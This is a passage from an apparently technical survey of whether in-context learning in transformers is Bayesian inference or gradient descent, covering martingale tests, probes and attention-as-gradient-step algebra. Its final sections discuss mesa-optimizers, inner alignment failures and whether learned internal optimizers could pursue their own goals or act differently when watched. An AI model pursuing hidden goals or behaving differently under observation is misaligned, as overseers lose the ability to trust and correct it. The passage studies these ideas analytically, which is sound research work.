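| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

In a game of three tosses, the two forecasters agree after every possible history, so we can't determine from their forecasts which prior to attribute. Forecasts over $n$ tosses determine only the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^n$ under the prior, and many priors share those averages. This is the same many-to-one relation as in ridge regression, and here it matters once the forecaster is given a coin with two heads.

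The theorem favors the memorizing forecaster, because the training sequences come only from the urns in the training set. With few urns the transformers did behave that way. With many they behaved like the generalizing forecaster, even though it does worse on the training distribution. In between, networks often generalized first and shifted toward memorizing as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues modeled this as a trade-off between how well each forecaster fits the data and how complex it is. With three fitted parameters, their model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without any access to the weights. (It also treats training itself as a kind of Bayesian updating, which is a separate restatement.)

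So "the prior is the training distribution" belongs in the dictionary as a factual hypothesis, and in these experiments it was sometimes false.

### From urns to language models

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that language models learn in context by implicit Bayesian inference. They assumed that each pretraining document has a hidden concept and that its text comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and produces a word from each. The worked examples in a prompt are then evidence about the concept they share. A language model that has learned the distribution of documents will average over the possible concepts, and its predictions improve as the examples narrow down the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that this inference can succeed even though a string of separate examples doesn't look like an ordinary document.

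The original result is about idealized documents and a model that fits their distribution. Applying it to a commercial language model requires the further claims that real text is enough like a mixture of such documents and that training got close enough to the minimum loss.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that many influential papers, including Xie's, assume that the examples in a prompt are independent draws from one source, often without saying so. The order of such draws carries no information, so a good forecaster's probabilities should be exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence should not depend on the order of its items.

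A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti connects this property to Bayesian inference. Under mild conditions, if a forecaster's probabilities are exchangeable for sequences of every length, then there is a prior $\pi(\theta)$ such that

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^n p(z_i\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta \quad\text{for every } n.$$

The converse is easy, because the order of the factors in a product makes no difference. We can therefore translate any exchangeable forecaster into a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent draws from an unknown source, but no choice of prior makes this possible for a forecaster that isn't exchangeable.

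The theorem requires exchangeability at every length because a finite exchangeable sequence may not be a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws. For example, if two balls, one red and one blue, are drawn without replacement, the orders red-blue and blue-red are equally likely, so the pair is exchangeable. But no such mixture can rule out both red-red and blue-blue while allowing the other two orders. Prompts have a limited length, so the theorem applies to real models only as an idealization.

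The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable prior exists mathematically. Our table of counts, extended to any number of tosses, is exchangeable and so has such a prior, but no part of the table stores it.

We learn very little from calling a forecaster Bayesian unless we also impose exchangeability or some similar restriction. Any forecaster with consistent probabilities is trivially Bayesian, since we can give it a prior that puts all its weight on the hypothesis that the data follow its own forecasts.

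### The martingale tests

Checking every ordering of a long sequence is impractical, so Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. It requires that the forecast for the next item equal the forecast for any later item, averaged over what might come in between. The coin forecaster passes. After three heads it gives 4/5 for the fourth toss, and for the fifth it gives

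$$\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac46=\tfrac45.$$

Another forecaster looks only at the last toss and gives a 2/3 chance of a repeat. After a head, it gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss but only $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac59$ on the one after.

The property matters in practice when people use a model to fill in missing data. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the rest, one at a time. The patients have no natural order. If the forecast for a patient changes with whether the model fills in that patient first or last, the company's decision depends on an arbitrary ordering.

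The researchers gave language models a sequence of data from a known source and let them continue it many times. They then checked whether later generated values differed on average from earlier ones, and whether earlier values helped predict the changes. They compared the results with the 95% range for a reference Bayesian forecaster. The models, all now several generations old, were Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

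- With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range. GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 generated tosses, violations were more common.
- With 100 draws from a bell curve with mean −1 and 50 generated values, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated.
- With 80 short descriptions of patients and 40 generated ones, both models tested (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) deviated.

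Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their results on short coin runs count least against the hypothesis, and they explain that long runs are hard to interpret because a model's small chance of error at each step accumulates. At 1% per step, about 22% of runs would contain an error after 25 steps and 63% after 100.

A Bayesian forecaster could also fail the martingale test. The last-toss forecaster violates the martingale property, but its forecasts are exactly right for a process in which each outcome tends to repeat the one before. Training text contains many strings of digits that aren't coin tosses, and a Bayesian could allow for that. The results do count against the narrower claim that these models treated the data as independent draws from one unknown source, which is the claim that de Finetti's theorem is about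 and the one that matters for the drug company.

### Drift that settles down

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test in a setting closer to ordinary use. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. With only a few possible answers, they could read each one's exact probability from the model instead of estimating it from samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on one commonsense benchmark question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. In further tests with two models and 50 questions from three benchmarks, starting the run with a few separately sampled answers reduced the drift. So did fine-tuning the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones.

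The martingale property requires a level average, but a level average isn't enough to establish it, as Kim and colleagues say. If half of all runs give answer A a probability of 70%, the other half give it 30%, and every run switches to the other value at each step, the average stays at 50%. But a run at 70% will predictably be at 30% next, and the martingale property rules out such predictable changes within a run. Even a forecaster that fully satisfies the property may still not be exchangeable, though it gets closer to exchangeability as the sequence grows.

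Kim and colleagues go further and suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it fails to access at first. Their accuracy figures give some reason to doubt this added claim. When asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 61.2% of the questions in TinyMMLU, a small general-knowledge test. With long runs of repeated answers, accuracy was 46.0%. Starting those runs with five separately sampled answers brought it back to 61.2%. If the long runs uncovered the model's true belief, it would be odd for that belief to be so much less accurate than its first answer.

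A model's probabilities can also be stable but wrong, so coherence does not guarantee calibration. A calibrated forecaster is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and the usual error score measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The five starting answers lowered this error from 0.176 to 0.128 on TinyMMLU but raised it from 0.127 to 0.197 on the commonsense test.

### Updating by written calculation

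The results differ when a model can work through the problem before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state probabilities and compared these with correct Bayesian calculations.

The researchers first checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent enough to count as beliefs. Someone who gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and its only alternative 0.5 will pay 1.1 for a pair of bets that always returns 1. This guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and it is possible exactly when the probabilities break the basic axioms. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, the models broke the axioms more than half the time in almost every comparison. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

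The main test used an invented world of proteins. A model received a prior over eight classes of protein, a full description of how six experiments behave, and the results so far, and had to state the posterior. Without reasoning, all five models tested ended far from the right answer. By the end, a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments gave the true class at least 30 percentage points more probability than they did. When the three models that could reason at length before answering did so, their posteriors were close to exact, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program.

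In a harder version, where the posterior has no exact formula, reasoning wasn't enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but sometimes made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

These results are impressive, but they don't support Xie and colleagues' claim, which was about what happens when a model simply predicts the next word. Without reasoning, the models failed. A model that writes down Bayes' rule and applies it gets the answer much as a statistics student would, and we don't need the log-loss theorem to explain why that works. The mechanistic claim is much easier to check here, though, because the Python program computes a posterior and anyone can read the code.

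The difference affects how engineers should build systems out of language models. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the models' own updating is generally not Bayesian, and that the program directing them should do the Bayesian part. In one example, a controller keeps a probability that a piece of code will pass its tests and calls another tool only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Filbry and colleagues reply to such designs that models that reason may no longer need tight external control. They would still keep an explicit record of beliefs, because the models are inconsistent between conversations.

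### A theorem and its title

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) has the most strongly worded title in this literature, but its theorem is about regression. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from one unknown function, and the network must predict the output for a new input. The pairs are independent given the function, so the prompts are exchangeable by construction.

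The network is a simplified transformer. In an ordinary transformer, attention lets the network weight some parts of the prompt more than others. Wakayama and Suzuki use uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight. Their network turns each example into a list of features, averages the lists, and computes a forecast from the average and the new input, so the order of the examples can't affect the forecast.

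For this class of networks they prove an upper bound on the average squared difference between the network's forecasts and those of the ideal Bayesian forecaster. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound has the form

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $m$ is the number of features, $N$ the number of training prompts, $p$ their length, $d$ the dimension of an example and $\alpha$ a measure of how smoothly the ideal forecast varies with the prompt. With enough features and enough data, the difference goes to zero. The proof assumes that the functions and inputs are bounded and that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training data.

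This is a substantial behavioral result. It concerns forecasts, in a setting chosen so that order doesn't matter, and Wakayama and Suzuki say plainly that the bound is specific to uniform attention. The title promises more, since "in-context learning" usually refers to what ordinary language models do with ordinary prompts. "Is Bayesian inference" also suggests a mechanism, but the network that their proof constructs sorts the examples into a smoothed histogram and computes a forecast from that. It is close to being our table of counts. (A trained network need not resemble the constructed one, and a rival account has transformers running gradient descent on the examples in a prompt.)

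Some evidence extends beyond the theorem. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a network with GPT-2's architecture, which uses ordinary attention, on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. Its distance from the ideal forecaster fell as they increased the number or the length of the training prompts. A formula that combined both quantities accounted for 91% of the variation, while formulas with only one of them accounted for 3% or less.

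### What the Bayesian restatement adds

The same paper also contains a good argument for restating the problem in Bayesian terms. Let $f$ be the true value, $M$ the network's forecast and $B$ the Bayesian forecast, which under squared error is the mean of $f$ given the data $D$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M)^2\mid D\big] = (M-B)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f\mid D).$$

The cross term vanishes because $B$ is the mean. Wakayama and Suzuki call the first term, averaged over prompts, the Bayes gap, and they call the second term the posterior variance.

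After three heads, the Bayesian forecast for the coin is 0.8, and the posterior variance of $f$, the coin's true probability of heads, is about 0.027. If a network forecasts 0.7, its Bayes gap is 0.01 and its total expected error is about 0.037. More training could remove the 0.01, but only more tosses could reduce the remaining 0.027, because three tosses don't contain enough information about the coin.

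The split holds for any network, with any kind of attention, and requires no assumptions about how the network makes its predictions. It is the kind of gain Hunt described in reformulations of mechanics, because it changes what we need to know. Someone whose model predicts poorly from short prompts can use the two terms to assess separately whether more training or more examples would help. Wakayama and Suzuki show, for example, that when a prompt comes from one of several families of functions, the extra error from not knowing the family falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example favors the right family on average.

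### Does the description explain anything?

Psychologists have argued about this longer than machine-learning researchers have. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, criticized work that explains human thinking from rational principles while setting aside the processes that produce it. They compared it to behaviorism, which tried to do psychology without referring to anything inside the head. According to *The Bayesian boom*, a review of the dispute, they also objected that Bayesian models are poorly constrained by data and often only restate existing mechanistic explanations. Defenders of Bayesian psychology replied that the field does study algorithms and brains, and that nobody held the extreme position Jones and Love attacked.

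The objection about constraints is weaker for small trained networks than it was for people. Psychologists can't look up a person's prior, so they may be tempted to choose one that fits the behavior. Mikulik and colleagues knew the distribution of tasks because they wrote it, and Wurgaft and colleagues could say in advance what each of their two forecasters would do. This knowledge let Bayesian descriptions predict behavior successfully in these experiments. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, the objection is as strong as it was for people. Nobody can state the model's prior independently, so a surprising answer can always be explained by assuming an unusual prior.

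The objection about mechanism stands in both cases. Predicting a transformer's outputs without access to its weights is a strong achievement, but for that same reason we learn little from the prediction about what the weights do. Wu (2026) makes a philosophical version of this point in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*. Updating changes the probabilities of hypotheses that a learner can already represent, so correct posterior predictions don't explain how the learner came to represent those hypotheses or how it uses them.

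For many purposes, the mechanistic claim doesn't have to be true. An engineer who wants to know how many examples to put in a prompt can use the Bayesian forecaster as an idealization and measure the error. But someone who wants to find a model's beliefs by inspecting its activity, or to change those beliefs, needs the claim to be true.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests the Bayesian description of in-context learning by measuring how often two fine-tuned versions of the language model Gemma-2 9B agree with a Bayesian program. The task is to recommend one of three flights to a user whose preferences the model has to infer from earlier choices. A version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, while a version fine-tuned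 on the users' true choices agreed with it 69% of the time.

To look for the beliefs themselves, the researchers then fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered an approximation of the program's posterior from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, more accurately in the first. They found no such signal in the original model, which answers the worry about random networks. When the researchers altered the internal activity to insert a particular belief about the user, the first model's recommendations changed partly to match. Moving the first model's beliefs into the second improved the second model's recommendations, but not to the level of the first.

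This is evidence that a language model can contain something like a Bayesian belief and use it. But the models were trained on one narrow task, either to imitate a Bayesian program or to predict users' choices, so it doesn't show that ordinary in-context learning works the same way. Even in these models, the belief was only loosely linked to the recommendations. Recommendations were closer to the program's where probes could read the intended choice more accurately, but not significantly closer where probes could read the belief more accurately.

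## In-context learning restated as gradient descent

A second account of in-context learning describes how a transformer computes its predictions as well as what those predictions are. On this account, the transformer fits a small model to the examples in its prompt by gradient descent, then uses that model to make its prediction. This happens in one pass through the network, and the network's own weights stay fixed. The algebra behind the account is easy to check by hand, but it is much less clear whether the account describes any real language model.

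### One attention layer and one gradient step

An attention layer works on tokens, the lists of numbers that represent the pieces of a prompt. It multiplies each token by learned matrices to get a key, a query and a value. To update a token, the layer scores how well that token's query matches every key, then adds up the values, weighted by these scores. Ordinary transformers first pass the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, while linear attention uses the raw scores.

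The construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, $x=1, y=2$ and $x=2, y=3$, and asks for $y$ at $x=1$. A linear model predicts $wx$, starts at $w=0$ and has the loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2.$$

The gradient at $w=0$ is $-(2\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 2) = -8$. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves $w$ to 0.8, so the prediction at $x=1$ is 0.8.

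Now take a linear attention layer. Each example is a token holding $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the question is a token holding $x=1$ and an empty slot. Von Oswald and colleagues choose the matrices so that the key is $x_i$, the query is the question's $x$, and the value is the starting model's error on the example:

| Example | Value (error at $w=0$) | Key times query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1, y=2$ | −2 | 1 | −2 |
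| $x=2, y=3$ | −3 | 2 | −6 |

The products sum to −8. The layer multiplies this by 0.1 and writes −0.8 in the empty slot, and a final change of sign gives 0.8. (The 2022 paper averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales the step size.)

The two routes agree for any examples, any starting weight $w_0$ and any step size $\eta$. The change in the prediction for a question $x_q$ is

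$$-\eta\Big[\sum_i (w_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i\Big]x_q \;=\; -\eta\sum_i (w_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i x_q).$$

Gradient descent, on the left, computes a new weight and then applies it to the question. Attention, on the right, compares each example with the question first and never computes a new weight. The results match because we can multiply by $x_q$ first or last without changing the answer.

Each further layer can take another gradient step. The first layer also updates the example tokens, subtracting the new prediction from each $y_i$, so 2 becomes 1.2 and 3 becomes 1.4. A second layer with the same matrices adds $0.1\,(1.2\cdot 1 + 1.4\cdot 2) = 0.4$, for a total of 1.2, which matches the result of a second gradient step. With more layers, the total approaches 1.6, the weight with the lowest loss.

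But the same layer fits other descriptions just as well. We can read $0.1\,x_i x_q$ as the similarity between an example and the question. The layer then adds up the known answers, weighted by similarity, to get $0.1\cdot 2 + 0.2\cdot 3 = 0.8$. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and it involves no loss and no gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues point this out but consider the description limited because it covers only a single layer, whereas deeper networks can keep reducing the loss.

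Even if we assume the layer is doing gradient descent, we can't tell from one layer's output which loss it is descending. *MesaNet*, a 2025 paper by von Oswald and others about a new kind of attention layer, derives linear attention from a different loss, $-y\,w\,x$, taking the examples one at a time. In our case the first example moves $w$ from 0 to 0.2 and the second moves it to 0.8, which is exactly the value that the squared error gives after one pass. Further passes through the examples would separate the two losses, since the squared error leads to 1.6 while the other loss has no minimum and raises $w$ by 0.8 on every pass.

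So the source result is an identity between two formulas. The dictionary between them matches keys to inputs, values to errors, and one of the layer's matrices to a step size. "The layer learns by gradient descent" adds a claim if it means that gradient descent is the right description of the layer and kernel smoothing is not.

### Which weights does training find?

People who cite this algebra may be making any of three claims:

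- Some choice of weights makes a transformer do gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.
- Training arrives at such weights in small networks that learn linear problems.
- Large language models learn from their prompts this way.

The construction proves that such weights exist, but similar constructions exist for many other algorithms. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) constructed transformers that approximate ridge regression and ordinary least squares as closely as desired. The existence of suitable weights therefore gives us no reason to prefer gradient descent over these other algorithms as an explanation of in-context learning.

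The evidence about training is more informative. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear problems, each with ten examples and ten input dimensions. They compared it with a layer built by hand from their construction, whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 problems. The two layers made almost the same predictions on 10,000 new problems. Both also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than any in training.

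Two layers can behave the same way through different mechanisms, so the researchers also compared the weights. After one correction for scale, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. This is good mechanistic evidence, which work describing in-context learning as Bayesian inference mostly lacks.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the match. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. The result depends on the distribution of inputs, and according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), it holds for Gaussian inputs. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues proved in 2023 that the best such layer takes one step of preconditioned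 gradient descent, which rescales the step in different directions to suit the shape of the loss. These theorems also make the experiment less surprising, because a layer this simple can do little else.

Networks with more layers no longer match plain gradient descent. Two-layer networks did better than two gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step and has one extra number to tune. For five separate layers, they had to tune a step size and a transformation for each layer, or ten numbers. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but simply averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked. When they put softmax back, a single layer could not match gradient descent, although two attention heads can approximately cancel the error that softmax introduces.

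Other researchers describe similar networks differently. In Garg, Tsipras and colleagues' *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a transformer with 20-dimensional inputs came close to exact least squares, with an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) finds that trained transformers improve at the faster rate typical of methods that use the curvature of the loss. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a set of weights that lets linear attention compute the least-squares answer from its formula, without iteration. A transformer trained with a penalty on large weights learned that set.

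In all these results, small transformers trained on linear problems learn to solve least-squares problems, often in a way that resembles an iterative algorithm. The term "gradient descent" is accurate for one linear layer but loose for the rest. Even the looser claim may not hold for ordinary transformers. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) says it is unclear whether findings from simplified settings transfer to standard transformers trained end to end.

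### Do language models work this way?

Damai Dai and colleagues made the strongest version of the claim in a 2023 paper that describes in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. They compared how a model's internal activity changed when examples were added to its prompt with how it changed after fine-tuning on those examples, and reported that the two changes had similar directions.

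Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same kind of model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. They found a flaw in one of the two similarity scores. It rescaled the activity before computing the change, and as a result two unrelated random changes could score 0.25. They corrected both scores and added a control that the original study had lacked, a model with random weights. A score of 1 would mean that the changes point in exactly the same direction:

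| Similarity of the change in | Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention output | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention scores | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The columns are text-classification datasets. An untrained model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. For attention output, it matched or beat the trained model on four of the five datasets. Comparisons with Bayesian forecasters showed a similar weakness when Mikulik and colleagues tested random networks. Although all the similarity values are low, the trained model was clearly ahead on attention scores for two or three datasets, so Deutch and colleagues slightly overstate the result when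 they say that untrained models do at least as well.

Deutch and colleagues also point out a structural difference: what happens at a layer in a forward pass depends only on earlier layers, whereas the change to a layer's weights in fine-tuning also depends on gradients from later layers. They tried a form of gradient descent that trains each layer using only information available at that layer. Average similarity over six datasets rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention output and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores, which is still far from a match.

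Deutch and colleagues note that some of the dispute comes from using "gradient descent" in two senses. In the linear experiments, it means improving a small model that exists only in the network's activations, while in Dai and colleagues' work it means training the language model itself. Evidence against in-context learning being gradient descent in one sense is not necessarily evidence against it in the other.

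Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to both versions. They point out that von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks only on regression prompts, while language models train on ordinary text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product. This is their best point, because the earlier results are about training in which adapting to examples is the whole task.

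Their argument from sparsity is weaker. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would have to be zero. The real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. But the construction fixes only certain products of these matrices, as its inventors say, and matrices with far fewer zeros can have the same products.

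Shen and colleagues also argue that the order of examples affects in-context learning in language models, but can't affect a full-batch gradient step, which adds up the contributions of all the examples. When they gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. This rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, and also with the exchangeable Bayesian forecasters of the previous section.

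It doesn't rule out every kind of gradient descent. A version that takes examples one at a time depends on their order. With our two examples and the squared error, it gives 0.72 in one order and 0.74 in the other. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, analyses of transformers in which each token can attend only to earlier ones often arrive at this version. Shen and colleagues anticipated this objection and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with two order-dependent methods, but the model's in-context predictions were still considerably more sensitive to order than its predictions after fine-tuning.

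Finally, they compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples from four datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or one matrix in a middle or deep layer, where the small internal model might plausibly be. In-context learning was usually more accurate. Switching from in-context learning to fine-tuning also changed the ten most probable next words more than reordering the in-context examples did. Fine-tuning gave accuracies between 36% and 49% with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%.

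These results count heavily against the idea that a prompt works like fine-tuning. They provide less evidence about a small model inside the network's activations, because the researchers trained for 200 passes through the examples rather than a few steps, and had to guess which matrix to train. The researchers acknowledge that searching every part of the network was infeasible, and conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

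In-context learning may not have a single mechanism. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small transformer on several interleaved number sequences, each marked with a label. When a sequence resumed, the network used the label to predict the first item. From the second item on, it mostly ignored the label and relied on the latest observation. The two abilities appeared at different points in training and used separate circuits. Training checkpoints of the language model OLMo showed a similar gap between first and second words on a translation task, which fits the same explanation but doesn't establish it.

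Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extend the restatement to rewards in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They consider prompts that contain a model's earlier outputs with a score for each, and prove that attention can add up the outputs weighted by their scores, much as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, does. The match is exact only under the simplifying conditions they state. Like the earlier results, this one shows that suitable weights exist, and Kwon and colleagues' experiments with reversed rewards count against the idea that language models work this way.

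### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove something that does apply to large models. In each block of a transformer, an ordinary feed-forward network follows the attention layer. Let $W$ be its first weight matrix, $a$ the attention output for some token without the context, and $a'$ the output with it. The feed-forward network receives $Wa'$. We can get exactly the same result without the context by adding to $W$ the matrix

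$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},$$

because $(W+\Delta W)a = Wa + W(a'-a) = Wa'$. Many matrices would do this, and theirs is the smallest. It exists whenever $a$ isn't zero.

Suppose the weight is 3 and the context changes the attention output from 2 to 5. The network computes $3\cdot 5 = 15$, and a weight of 7.5 would give the same result from the original 2. For another token, the context might change the output from 4 to 5, and then the equivalent weight is 3.75. The weight change depends on the token, so a prompt doesn't correspond to any one set of new weights. Computing the change also requires $a'$, the attention output with the context, so we have to run the model with the context first.

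The proof places almost no conditions on the network. It holds for any context and any weights, including random ones, and for recurrent networks as well as attention. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the design of Google's Gemma models. Because the theorem is equally true of an untrained network that gets nothing useful from its prompt, it can't explain why trained models benefit from theirs.

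Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of changes $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ counts as gradient descent if we may choose a new loss at every step, since a linear loss with gradient $-G_i/h$ and a step size of $h$ always works. Similarly, the trivial Bayesian can match any forecaster by choosing the right prior. To get a loss related to the task, they assume linear attention and specific weights, and then they recover von Oswald and colleagues' single step.

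In networks trained on linear regression, the implicit weight changes and actual fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is an empirical finding about small regression models, separate from the theorem.

The restatement still has a practical use. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) averages the changes over many tokens to get one fixed change that approximately replaces part of a prompt. This also gives a reason for an existing way to steer a model, which is to add the average difference between its activations with and without an instruction. Anyone who uses the fixed change has to measure its error on new inputs.

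### A least-squares solver called a mesa-optimizer

In a 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues say that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", citing Hubinger and colleagues. The term also appears in the title of a 2023 paper by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. The networks in the 2023 paper learned to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. Each sequence had its own hidden rule, which produced each item from the one before. With linear rules, a single linear layer again implemented one gradient step almost exactly. Standard seven-layer transformers had about the same error as seven steps of a more elaborate least-squares algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy and not to imitate the networks.

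They call the learned mechanism a mesa-optimizer "to emphasize that it is acquired through training". They also designed a "mesa-layer", an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly, with a penalty on large weights as in ridge regression. Given our two examples and a negligible penalty, one such layer would output 1.6.

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) built language models of up to a billion parameters from an improved version of this layer. The layer solves the least-squares problem with conjugate gradients, a standard numerical method, in up to 30 steps per token, or about nine on average if it stops once the answer is accurate enough. The models predicted text better than other recurrent designs but recalled details from the prompt less well than transformers.

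In 2023, "mesa" referred to an optimizer that nobody had programmed, but *MesaNet* (2025) uses it for a solver that its programmers wrote. By the 2023 explanation, this solver would not be a mesa-optimizer, because training didn't produce it. *MesaNet* says that training finds the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves", meaning that training chooses which numbers each layer should predict from which others.

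An iterative least-squares algorithm learned in training arguably meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, since it searches possible values of $w$ for one with a low loss. The 2023 results are therefore modest evidence that gradient descent can produce internal optimization when the task calls for it and the network can express it. The 2023 work calls this a "toy model" and says that more work is needed outside it.

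A mild form of the inner alignment problem carries over too. When the researchers gave their sequence-trained networks ordinary regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$, the networks paired every item with the next one, so they treated $x_2$ as a target to predict from $y_1$. In our example this adds the false pair $2 \to 2$, which alone would move the best weight from 1.6 to 1.33. The error of the real networks even rose for a while as they saw more examples. An internal objective that suited training was wrong for a new task, as with Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent. Tuning a single separator token between the examples fixed much of the problem.

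But the result was bad predictions, not competent pursuit of the wrong goal. A least-squares solver takes the data as given and adjusts $w$ to fit them. The calculation doesn't compare possible futures, so nothing in it would lead the solver to influence what data it receives or to behave differently when someone is watching. Its objective also covers only the current sequence. *MesaNet* contains many such solvers, whose objectives differ widely between layers and heads, and none of these objectives is that of the whole model. A language model built from these layers might still come to pursue goals of its own, but finding that it fits linear models to its context would not be evidence of that.

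## Meta-reinforcement learning restated as a learned inner optimizer

The 2016 networks trained on slot-machine problems take actions and receive rewards, whereas a least-squares solver only fits numbers. If such a network contains an optimizer, it might be optimizing for some outcome in the world, which is what alignment researchers worry about. In 2020, several of them debated whether these experiments and a 2018 follow-up had already produced such an optimizer.

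### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally, guided by an objective explicitly represented inside it. They coined "mesa-optimizer" as a counterpart to "meta-optimizer", for a trained model one level below the base optimizer instead of one level above. The word refers to the whole network when it runs this kind of search, and doesn't imply a second agent hidden inside it.

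"Risks from Learned Optimization" also separates three easily confused objectives. The base objective is what training rewards. The mesa-objective is the criterion the model itself uses in its search. The behavioral objective is the one an ideal observer would infer from the model's behavior. Everything has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap can be described as perfectly optimizing for behaving like a bottle cap, but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective. An observer can therefore give a sensible answer to "what is this network optimizing for?" even when nothing inside the network corresponds to that answer.

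Why would training produce internal search at all? Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model. Training has a budget $P$ of "optimization power" and must prepare a model for $N$ environments that each need a completely different strategy. It can spend the budget on tuning a strategy for each environment, or on building a model that does $x$ units of work by itself in whichever environment it meets. Building such a model costs $f(x)$. Each environment then receives

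$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

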